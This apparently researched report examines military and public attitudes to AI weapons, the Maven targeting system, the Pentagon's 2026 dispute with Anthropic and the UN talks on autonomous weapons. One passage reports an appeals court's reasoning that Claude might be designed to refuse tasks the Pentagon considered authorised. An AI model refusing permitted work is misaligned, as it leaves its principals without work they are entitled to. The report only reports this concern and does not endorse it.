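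The most serious objections came from people who fly drones. In *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*, Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018) point out that Macdonald and Schneider's sample included observers who lack the certification to control air strikes, and that about half of the Marine Corps' controllers are aircrew on crewed planes. Macdonald and Schneider found respondents through other respondents, so the sample can't represent all controllers. They also finished in early 2015, before most of the urban fighting against Islamic State, in which drone crews built much of their reputation.

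Anderson and colleagues also cite what controllers did. In the Libyan city of Sirte, over 70% of Reaper strikes were close enough to friendly troops to put them at significant risk, some within 25 metres. Almost 90% of the survey's respondents preferred a crewed aircraft in this situation. Across the Middle East command, drones flew a third of the US Air Force's sorties but fired in only 7% of its strikes in 2015 and 9% in 2016, though they often found targets for crewed aircraft. The strike record proves that controllers were willing to use drones at close range, but it can't show what they would have chosen with every aircraft available. The drone crews also have an obvious interest in the answer.

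Macdonald and Schneider's *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies* remains useful despite these objections. It varied the danger within one set of respondents, and the sampling faults can't easily explain why the same people were so much surer in one scenario than in another. The Australian cadets offer some support too, as they were far less willing to deploy beside a fully autonomous robot than beside one under human control. Neither study included civilians, and it would be difficult to put them in a comparable position. They can imagine calling in an air strike 50 metres away, but they have little reason to expect that they will ever have to.

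Blame is also a personal risk. Most military respondents in the Georgia Tech survey would hold senior commanders responsible for an autonomous robot's lethal mistake, and an officer could one day face an inquiry into such a mistake. Fear of blame should make commanders warier than both the people they command and civilians. Senior American officers did tolerate less error than officer cadets in Lushenko's experiments, but they were also older and had seen more combat.

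The surveys ask who should be responsible, but none asks soldiers whether they expect to be blamed or whether that affects what they would accept. Zwald and colleagues ran an experiment on how much Americans blame a drone's operator for civilian deaths when the machine does more of the work. It would be worth asking operators to guess the public's answers. If they expect more blame than the public would assign, part of their reluctance comes from a misunderstanding that better information could correct.

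### Self-selection

In countries without conscription, people choose to join the armed forces, and those who do are more likely than the public to be young, male and conservative. If this self-selection explains the gap, recruits should already differ from their classmates when they join, and the gap should disappear when researchers compare soldiers with similar civilians. The alternative explanation is socialisation, in which training and service change people's views. In that case, recruits should start out like everyone else and diverge over the years.

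Few studies survey people early enough to separate self-selection from the influence of the institution they join. One that does, *Late adolescents entering college intending a career as police officers* (Newman, Reny and colleagues, 2025), used surveys of over 13 million young people. Those who planned to join the police were further to the political right than other students before any police academy could have influenced them. Surveying school leavers about autonomous weapons and their plans to enlist would test for self-selection into the military in the same way.

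Research on the armed forces finds both self-selection and socialisation, though not in attitudes toward AI. *Distinctive Military Attitudes among U.S. Enlistees, 1976-1997* (2000) describes military personnel as above average in patriotism, nationalism and conservatism, and senior officers as more militant than civilians on many issues. Among young men just entering, the difference was slight. *Attitudes and opportunities* (2008) compared high school seniors with and without plans to serve, and included new students at the US Naval Academy. It also describes anticipatory socialisation, in which people who intend to join a group start adopting its views beforehand. Differences present on the first day of service may therefore partly reflect the influence of the armed forces.

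The views people bring to the military also partly survive training. In *The moral foundations of restraint*, Bell, Gift and Monten (2022) surveyed future American officers in 12 training battalions about conflicts between protecting civilians, protecting their own troops and gaining a military advantage. Democratic-leaning cadets gave civilians more priority than Republican-leaning ones, and part of this difference remained after long exposure to military training. These priorities matter for AI weapons, which tend to offer the prospect of greater safety for one's own troops in exchange for some risk of error.

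How much could the mix of people contribute? In the Brookings poll, men were 12 points more likely than women to support AI for warfare if adversaries were developing it (51% against 39%). Men make up about 82% of America's active-duty forces and 48% of its adults. If soldiers answered exactly like civilians of the same sex, the difference in support would be:

(0.82 − 0.48) × 12 ≈ 4 points

Politics may also explain a little of the gap. Gallup found that 44% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats expected AI to have a positive effect on national security. If the armed forces had 20 points more Republicans than the public and 20 points fewer Democrats, that would make soldiers 2 or 3 points more positive. This effect overlaps with that of sex, because men are more likely to be Republicans. Age works in the opposite direction, since soldiers are mostly young and younger adults are the least supportive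 of AI weapons in most American polls. The 2022 YouGov poll showed that adjusting for sex and age can leave most of a gap unexplained.

Recruits might also differ from civilians in hawkishness, which modestly predicted support in the nine-country survey. Soldiers would have to be far more hawkish than civilians for this to matter much, and it isn't certain that they are. *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone Than Statesmen?* describes the common scholarly view that officers are more cautious than civilian leaders about starting a war because they know what combat is like. It also suggests they may be cautious mainly because civilian leaders can punish them for a disaster. Someone reluctant to start a war can still want every available weapon once it has started, and questions about AI weapons mostly concern the second attitude.

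Kertzer's other analysis is the best evidence that composition matters for elites in general. It covers 1,504 foreign policy questions that American polls asked both foreign policy leaders and the public between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986 before adjusting for demographic characteristics, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after. In the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), Kertzer argues that many gaps come from who elites are and not from their expertise.

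Guntermann and Lenz checked this on other data, using people in the experiments who had received no special information. They found an unadjusted correlation of 0.87. Either way, leaders and the public tend to favour the same policies.

A correlation of this kind can hide the gap, though, because it measures whether the two groups rank policies in the same order. If officers were 12 points more supportive than the public on every question, the correlation would be a perfect 1. Foreign policy leaders are also better educated and usually older than the public, while soldiers differ from civilians in other ways, so adjusting for demographics removes different differences in each case. Kertzer's result is a good reason to adjust for demographics before attributing any of the gap to military experience, but it doesn't show how much of the gap would remain.

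Selection also happens within the armed forces. *From Citizen Soldier to Secular Saint* (2021) reports a survey of more than 1,200 American officers and West Point cadets about politics, sacrifice and pride in service. Those in the minority by race, sex or political views sometimes answered quite differently from their peers. A single figure for "the military" therefore depends on which soldiers replied, and it could change with recruitment even if no soldier changed their mind.

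### Ranking the explanations

The explanations below are ranked by how well each accounts for a difference between soldiers and civilians, which is a stricter test than whether it influences attitudes.

| Explanation | Does it change what people accept? | Do soldiers and civilians differ on it? | Likely effect on soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-selection | Probably: sex and party predict support in several polls | Yes | A few points keener, partly offset by age |
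| 2. Personal risk | Probably, from one contested study | Yes | Warier of machines that fight nearby |
| 3. Threat | Yes, in a randomised experiment | Unknown | Unknown |
| 4. Trust in institutions | Unknown | Probably | Unknown |

Threat has the best experimental evidence but ranks third as an explanation, because a factor that moves both groups by 15 points doesn't change the gap between them. Self-selection and personal risk are close for first place. Sex and age are easy to measure, and armies clearly differ from the public on both, whereas the case for personal risk relies on a sample of controllers from more than ten years ago and on cadets who had not yet deployed. But personal risk better explains why some soldiers are more hostile to autonomous weapons than civilians are, since the selection of men and conservatives predicts the opposite.

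Trust ranks low mostly because data are lacking, so it could move up quickly. Any survey of both groups could easily include a question about confidence in one's own armed forces.

To test threat properly, researchers would tell a random half of the soldiers and a random half of the civilians that China had fielded an autonomous weapon, then compare how much this raised support among soldiers and among civilians. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise 10 points larger among soldiers than among civilians, they would need about 800 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 1,600 soldiers.

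## How do these attitudes affect what armed forces buy and use?

Soldiers' reactions have changed how American targeting software works and which companies supply parts of it. Engineers and firms that refused to cooperate changed which companies sold AI to the Pentagon, but the Pentagon kept buying it. Public opinion has had the least visible effect. In a March 2026 poll, more American voters sided with a company that wanted limits on military AI than with the defence secretary who had just blacklisted it, but the Pentagon kept the company on its blacklist.

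Showing that an attitude caused a purchase or a rule requires showing that the armed forces would have acted differently without it. This is difficult when a war, a growing budget and impatient leaders could also explain the decision.

### Soldiers and the Maven Smart System

The best-documented case is Maven, the targeting software that the United States used against Iran. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a single map that drew on 179 data sources at the American command for the Middle East in 2024. Computer vision puts a yellow box around a possible target. Maven is a decision-support system because the user can then select the target, compare the distance, fuel and time to strike of the aircraft or weapons that could hit it, order the attack and watch the result.

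The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) explains how the software came to be used by the artillery. The army first assigned an intelligence brigade to the project, but Drew Cukor, the marine colonel in charge, wanted to connect intelligence with the units that fire. He found willing partners in the 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, and its commander, General Michael Kurilla.

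From then on, developers worked in 90-day cycles. The corps set a goal, companies wrote software to meet it, and soldiers tried the software in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which ended with live fire at practice targets. Company engineers worked beside the soldiers, taught them the system and noted what frustrated them.

Many soldiers doubted at first that AI would help the artillery. Most changed their minds after using it, but operators still switched off an algorithm when they noticed it becoming less accurate. When changing weather made one algorithm worse, soldiers told the developers, who improved it for different conditions. In the armaments centre's survey, soldiers wanted an emergency stop on any autonomous weapon. Maven's operators already had a similar control, which may be one reason they kept using the system.

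Soldiers' opinions also affected which companies got paid. Several vendors sometimes worked on the same task. The lead contractor, ECS Federal, used feedback from soldiers and programme staff to decide which to bring in, and it dropped others along the way.

Soldiers could get an algorithm fixed or replaced, but they probably could not have stopped the project. Bob Work, then deputy defence secretary, had created it and found the money, and Kurilla judged it by how efficiently the corps could hit targets. Probasco relied on interviews with people who had built or used a successful system. Researchers rarely write case studies of systems that soldiers disliked and abandoned, so nobody knows how often soldiers' doubts end a project.

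The army was impressed when about 20 people using Maven in an exercise matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war. But the Iraq cell was working in a real war, in which targets hide and civilians complicate strikes.

Maven then spread quickly, partly because its early users moved into more senior posts. Kurilla installed parts of it when he went to lead the Middle East command, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract worth up to $480 million with Palantir, the software company behind Maven's interface. The Pentagon raised the maximum to nearly $1.3 billion a year later, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). CSIS estimates that Maven has about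 80,000 users, but the estimate relies on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The number of users is also weak evidence of enthusiasm, because staff officers have to use whatever system their headquarters runs on.

Some senior sceptics also changed their minds. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth spent years questioning whether Maven was worth its price and whether AI skipped steps in the targeting process, then became Maven's most powerful backer, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site that summarised Katrina Manson's reporting. By then he led the intelligence agency that had taken over much of the programme. His objections may have been resolved, or running the programme may have led him to believe in it.

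Training has lagged behind use. In the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (2026), an official said that units were receiving Maven so fast that instruction had to catch up. Senior instructors were to develop a standard eight-hour course for operators. The army taught future trainers from 23 to 27 February 2026, and the bombing of Iran began on 28 February.

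Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which CSIS estimates is ten times what was possible before. On the same day, bombs hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that investigators had found the United States responsible.

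Nine days later, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record, which gives it its own line in the defence budget. The Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. If its purchases reflected the views of the officers in Lushenko's experiment, who reacted most strongly to civilian casualties, the Pentagon might have waited for the investigators to finish. But American responsibility for the strike doesn't mean that Maven picked the school. The contracts had also been growing for two years, so the war probably confirmed a decision that Pentagon leaders were already close to making.

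Maven's new status as a programme of record could help soldiers or weaken their influence. Probasco told DefenseScoop that the services lacked formal training for Maven because it didn't yet have that status, and that they are now instructed to provide it. She also thought Maven had grown so well because it had so little structure. A former senior defence official warned that Palantir could become the platform for all command and control, which would lock the Pentagon in for a decade. That could weaken soldiers' influence, because their complaints count for most while the Pentagon can still replace what they are complaining about.

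### Google leaves and Anthropic sets conditions

The 2018 staff protest led Google, Maven's most famous supplier, to leave the project. Palantir stepped in soon afterward and has been the main industry partner since. The protest changed who did the work, and perhaps how fast it went at first, but Maven was designed to continue if a supplier left. At least 21 companies took part in the version that the 18th Airborne Corps used, and the lead contractor could add or remove them within a cycle. In 2026 Google agreed to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

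Anthropic was harder to replace. It was the first leading AI company to put its model, Claude, on those networks, and Claude powered the language functions in Maven. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the relationship broke down.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than ordinary customers, permitting offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Only the contract imposed these limits, as Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon didn't treat the limits as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement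 worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. The two sides then exchanged draft contracts for months.

| Issue | Anthropic's terms | The Pentagon's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous warfare | Prohibited, because Claude could not yet do it reliably | Any lawful use |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibited, because existing law did not foresee what AI can do | Any lawful use |
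| Other military uses | Most restrictions dropped | Any lawful use |
| Exceptions | According to a Pentagon official, a call to Anthropic for permission in real time | No say for the company |

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology wasn't good enough yet, and many participants in the drone experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues said the same. The Pentagon's leaders mainly argued that the law and accountable officials should set the limits, and that a supplier should not be able to veto an operation.

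On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported in February that the department was pressing four leading AI companies, including Anthropic, to accept such terms.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for the Pentagon to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.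 The war began the next day, and the Pentagon reportedly used Claude through Maven to fight it.

Two courts have since reached different conclusions under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The judge found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and that Anthropic could not access or alter a model once the Pentagon had it. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the majority reasoned that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised.

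The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

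Anthropic's refusal led the Pentagon to stop buying from the company, even though it had praised the company's model. There is much less evidence that the refusal changed what the Pentagon can do with AI, since SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have all agreed to supply classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department would never again depend on a single AI company. If he keeps to that, the next firm to refuse will have less leverage than Anthropic had.

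The Pentagon's position also caused problems for the Pentagon itself. Michael admitted that he couldn't simply switch on other models, because fitting one into a classified system takes a lot of work. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, he was still writing to Amodei that the two sides were very close to a deal. In April, even while the government was punishing Anthropic, the National Security Agency began using the company's newer model, Mythos, according to news reports cited in the court's order.

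Tech company staff had less influence in 2026 than in 2018. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, but both companies made deals with the Pentagon. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Signatories of either brief may have objected to Anthropic's punishment without supporting its limits on weapons.

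### Voters and legislators

Most polls on the dispute favoured the company. ITIF (2026), the think tank behind the February poll on human control, reports that 53% of Americans would let AI companies restrict how others use their technology, including for autonomous weapons, while 29% would require them to give the military full access. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) describes a survey of 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March, after the designation. In that survey, 42% would let the company decide, 17% thought the military should be able to use any important American technology, and 23% chose a compromise between the company and the military.

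When Change Research described the actual dispute, 47% of voters sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth. Voters from military families were a little more sympathetic to the Pentagon but still favored Anthropic by 44% to 35%. If a fifth of the sample came from military families, the margin of error for their answers is about six points, so the difference from other voters could be due to chance. Their answers are also a poor substitute for soldiers' own views, because service members and their relatives gave very different answers about killer robots in YouGov's 2022 poll. Nobody seems to have polled serving personnel about Anthropic.

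Party allegiance helps explain why the majority had so little effect, since an administration loses little by ignoring a majority made up mostly of people who didn't vote for it. Republicans backed Hegseth by 62% to 14%, while Democrats backed Anthropic by 78% to 4%.

The public had some influence as customers. Claude overtook ChatGPT in American phone app downloads for the first time that week, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) linked to people siding with Anthropic. Revenue from new subscribers can offset some of the money a company loses by refusing a government, but this would do little for a company that sells only to governments.

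Congress could turn public concern into binding limits. The House bill on targeting software and the Senate committee's ban on AI launching nuclear weapons show that some legislators want such limits. It is hard to attribute either measure to the polls, because members also had the Iran war, the fight with Anthropic and a letter from former defence officials to consider.

Jungherr and colleagues discuss the idea of a permissive consensus, in which the public tolerates a policy and so leaves the government free to pursue it. The idea fits Maven fairly well, because the civilians they surveyed were uneasy mainly about weapons that kill without human approval. A government can greatly expand its use of targeting software without much public resistance, as long as it can say that a person made each decision.

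### Directive 3000.09 and Estonia's strategy

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before developers begin work and again before troops receive them. The Pentagon issued the first version in November 2012, six months before Carpenter's poll found that most Americans opposed such weapons, so the poll's findings can't have prompted the directive.

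The January 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons kept the requirement for human judgment and updated the text to reflect new offices and the AI ethics principles the department had adopted in 2020. Michael Horowitz, who had run several of the main surveys on autonomous weapons, headed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy at the time. Research on attitudes could therefore have informed the revision, but his role doesn't show that any survey result changed the text.

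In 2026 people were still arguing about the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but the bigger change came through contracts. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" gives up its own limits, so only the law and the Pentagon's internal policies restrict how its product is used. The directive is one of those policies, and the department's leaders can rewrite it without asking Congress or the supplier. Hegseth's January memo is the clearest example of an attitude, in this case his own, changing a rule. He called for replacing "utopian idealism" about responsible AI with "hard-nosed realism".

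Estonia is similarly enthusiastic about military AI. Its defence AI strategy of March 2025 commits 30% to 50% of the annual defence research budget to AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Estonia pledges major investments in military AI*. The uses range from intelligence analysis and targeting to logistics and office work, and the strategy promises better AI education for military personnel. A few days earlier, the government said it would raise defence spending from 3.3% to 5% of national income.

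The percentage for AI makes the spending sound larger than it is, because Estonia's research budget is small. Estonia's main priority is still weapons with enough ammunition, which account for €1.55 billion of the €5.3 billion defence budget for 2025 to 2028. AI is meant to help those weapons hit the right targets faster.

Public attitudes probably made the strategy easier to adopt, since civilians elsewhere in Europe accept most of these uses. But the stated reason for it is the war in Ukraine, and Tallinn is about 130 miles from the Russian border. The war may have changed attitudes and budgets at the same time. Finnish staff officers also became keener on using AI widely between 2023 and 2025, and they gave Russia as a main reason. In both countries, concern about Russia may explain any rise in both AI purchases and officers' enthusiasm.

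### Is soldiers' caution a problem?

People who want faster adoption tend to see caution as a delay that an enemy could exploit. In *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), SCSP, the nonprofit that worked with Gallup on its 2025 poll, calls relying on people to analyse images a strategic vulnerability. The volume of data makes this hard to dismiss. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images.

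But that argument supports AI that finds things, which soldiers already like, and doesn't show that they are wrong to resist machines that decide what to attack. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites earlier work suggesting that some military groups trust AI in theory while holding conservative views about its proper use and oversight. An army could give these groups far more AI help with satellite images without asking them to change those views.

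Critics see the same caution as a warning that leaders are ignoring. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) argues that the risks to soldiers and civilians are growing as the Pentagon races to adopt commercial AI. Manson's concern that speed is eroding the ability to check targets supports this view, as does the fact that the army was still preparing its standard Maven course when the war began.

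Probasco's account suggests that both sides are partly right, because soldiers' doubts changed with experience. Their early complaint that AI was useless to the artillery was an obstacle, but they dropped it once they had worked with the system. They later developed the habit of switching off a failing algorithm, and an army that treated this skill as reluctance would lose one of its best safeguards. Soldiers have to notice the failure first, though. In an exercise they can learn within hours that an algorithm has missed a practice target, but in a war they may have to wait for an investigation.

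## How do these attitudes affect the prospects for arms control?

Soldiers and civilians agree on enough to support some international rules for autonomous weapons, above all a rule that a person must decide when to kill, but their agreement has not produced a treaty. In November 2026 a conference of 128 countries put off deciding whether new rules would be binding, mainly because the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Officers and veterans helped bring about earlier bans on blinding lasers and landmines, but armies could spare those weapons more easily than they could now spare autonomous ones.

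### The public conscience

Public opinion has an unusual place in the law of war. In 1899 the Russian diplomat Friedrich Martens proposed a clause for the first Hague conventions to cover cases the delegates had failed to settle. Millar and Moon quote a modern version, under which people keep the protection of "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience" where no existing rule applies. Almost the same words appear in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft by the group of government experts who discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

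Campaigners argue that existing law was not written for machines that choose whom to kill, that the public conscience rejects such machines, and that states should therefore ban them. Lawyers disagree about how much the Martens clause can support. Opinion polls hardly matter if the clause only restates that customary law still applies when a treaty has a gap, but they matter a great deal if the public conscience can make a weapon illegal by itself. Millar and Moon are closer to the second view.

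The campaigners' main evidence is the Ipsos polls they commissioned. In 2018 about 61% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons, but only 66% of those opponents gave a moral reason, so about 40% of all respondents had a moral objection. Opposing a weapon because it might break down is not obviously a dictate of conscience, so the poll is a weaker basis for a legal argument than the 61% figure suggests.

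Critics reply that even the majority against these weapons depends on how the question is worded and on what adversaries do. American support for the weapons rises by about 15 points when rivals are building them. A public conscience that shifts when China fields a new weapon doesn't look like a firm basis for law.

Millar and Moon describe an experiment in which people who had watched a video of a bully beating up a teenager wanted harsher punishment in an unrelated negligence case than people who had watched abstract shapes. A survey question that mentions terrorists or threatened soldiers could stir up the same kind of anger and raise support for almost any weapon. Leaving out all context also biases the answers, because people then draw on films, an effect Millar and Moon call "Terminator Bias". They recommend asking about something only an autonomous weapon does, such as finding and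 killing a target without a person directing it.

The adversary polls are also limited as evidence about arms control. Brookings and Gallup asked what the United States should do if other countries developed AI weapons, whereas a treaty would aim to stop those countries too. Someone who wants American AI weapons only because China has them might prefer that neither country did, so the 15-point rise could reflect demand for a mutual limit. It could also mean that people don't trust rivals to keep their promises. To find out, pollsters would have to offer a choice between both sides having the weapons and neither having them, and vary the stated chance that the other side would cheat.

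### Where the talks stand

States have discussed autonomous weapons at CCW meetings since 2014. The convention has separate protocols for particular weapons, and its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol.

In 2023 the members told the expert group to write "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said it held 30 days of formal meetings over three years (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting). The group adopted its report by consensus in September 2026.

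The report contains a working definition of lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that international law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that can't comply with the law. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) also reports that the group removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethical considerations. The December draft had asked states to ensure "due regard for ethical considerations" when humans assess the legality of an attack. Human Rights Watch blames a few states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text.

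The definition is narrower than many people would expect. Before the group adopted it, the chair explained that it depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. But he distinguished between a category of targets, within which the machine picks what to hit, and a specific group that the attackers have chosen, such as one formation. On his reading, a drone that hunts any tank of a certain type is a lethal autonomous weapon, but a swarm that an officer sends against one formation apparently isn't. The Pentagon's directive draws a very similar line, though a voter who wants a person to approve every killing might well draw it somewhere else.

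Some governments accepted the report on the understanding that it changed nothing. Turkey's delegate said that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon, according to the United Nations transcript. The delegate added that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Russia's delegate later said there was no convincing argument for new restrictions and pointed to the weapons' advantages. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

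Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. Members will decide only after that whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons.

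The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed the CCW expert group's new mandate as a significant step forward, while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The mandate does go further than the previous one, since the group must now draft an instrument rather than only elements of one. However, the UN Secretary-General and the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross had called for a finished treaty by the end of 2026 (UNODA, *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*), and the new timetable makes that impossible within the CCW.

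The UN General Assembly doesn't need consensus, and its votes look much more encouraging. In 2025, 156 states backed a resolution asking the CCW group to finish its elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to the main campaign coalition, Stop Killer Robots (2025). The coalition's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 votes for the 2026 resolution. But these resolutions aren't binding, and by the campaign's own count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, only 98 states supported or were open to negotiating a treaty. At least 65 governments therefore voted for the 2026 resolution without being on that list.

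The United States launched the voluntary Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to *What is Human in Judgment?*, but China and Russia had not. The declaration covers military AI in general, including software that only gives advice. Endorsing states say they should train personnel to understand the limits of such systems and to resist automation bias.

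The other arrangement is even less formal. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. In 2024, by contrast, the White House said in writing that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even if both governments confirmed Bessent's account, an officer with only seconds to check each target could count as "involved."

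### Lasers and landmines

Armed forces have accepted bans on weapons before, and campaigners often cite two cases in which people with military experience played a part.

By the early 1990s several countries were working on lasers that could permanently blind soldiers at a distance. The ICRC had been bringing together military experts, lawyers and eye doctors to discuss these weapons since 1989. Some argued that blinding an enemy was better than killing him. But soldiers would be the main victims, and a weapon small enough to carry would be easy to copy. In September 1995 the American defence secretary, William Perry, renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently. The next month, the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol against them by consensus, before any army had used them widely.

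The ban on blinding lasers required armed forces to give up little. It prohibits lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but armies could keep the ones that measure distances, guide bombs or disable optical equipment, even if those sometimes blind someone by accident.

Landmines were harder to give up because armies had used them for decades. On 3 April 1996, fifteen retired senior American officers published an open letter to President Clinton in the *New York Times*, urging him to support a ban on anti-personnel mines as both humane and militarily responsible. They included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, and David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The same year, the ICRC published *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, a study by Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier. He examined 26 conflicts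 and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major role in the outcome.

These officers mattered because they could dispute the claim that armies needed mines with more authority than a humanitarian campaigner could. But they were retired, and the serving Joint Chiefs opposed giving up mines, chiefly because of the defence of South Korea. Clinton declined to sign the treaty.

After the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons produced only tighter limits on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban elsewhere, and 122 countries signed it in December 1997. The countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same. They would get stronger rules sooner, but without the countries that build most of the weapons. The United States, Russia, China and India have never joined the mine treaty.

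### A weapon that is becoming more useful

The campaign to ban landmines succeeded partly because its experts could say that mines didn't decide wars. Few officers would say that about autonomous weapons now. Jungherr and colleagues describe autonomous drones and ground robots as giving Ukraine a tactical advantage. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which argues for a treaty, warns that an arms race is speeding the spread of these weapons.

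In 2025 Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all moved to leave the mine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. If these governments want landmines back enough to leave a treaty they had kept for years, they are unlikely to accept a broad ban on something they consider more valuable.

Limits on autonomous weapons would also be harder to verify than limits on mines, which inspectors can count in a warehouse. A drone that waits for an operator's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update may be enough to convert it. Checking would probably require access to the code, and Turkey stated on record that nothing in the expert group's report should oblige a country to share source code or training data.

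The argument about civilian harm is also less stable than it is for mines, which kill farmers and children long after a war. Russia argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. The drone experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues suggests that much of the public would accept these weapons if that proved true, though people who object on principle would not. A treaty based on today's polls would therefore rest partly on a belief about accuracy that could change.

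The laser protocol may be the better model, because it prohibited a narrow use and left armies most of what they wanted. ICRC (2026) proposes a similar structure, with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and limits on the rest. Armies could keep autonomous systems that shoot down missiles, but not drones that search for infantry. However, an army short of soldiers may want those drones, whereas few armies had made plans that depended on blinding people.

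There has been no obvious equivalent of the Schwarzkopf letter. The closest recent case in the United States is probably the brief that retired senior officers filed in support of Anthropic, but that brief concerned a dispute about one supplier.

### Rules that both groups could accept

The surveys allow a rough guess at which rules would have support on both sides, though hardly anyone asked either group about international law.

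| Possible rule | Civilians | Soldiers and officers |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each lethal attack | 79% of Americans want a human to make the final decision | Many Finnish staff officers want humans to have the last word |
| Testing before use | Americans' choice between two drones changed sharply with their error rates | American soldiers want at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe |
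| No autonomous weapons that target people | Rated an AI that destroys "enemy units" 4.5 out of 7 in nine countries | Under 12% of Australian cadets thought it important to reduce harm to enemy fighters |
| No military AI at all | Rated five other uses about 5 out of 7 | Most Finnish staff officers in 2025 wanted AI used as widely as possible |

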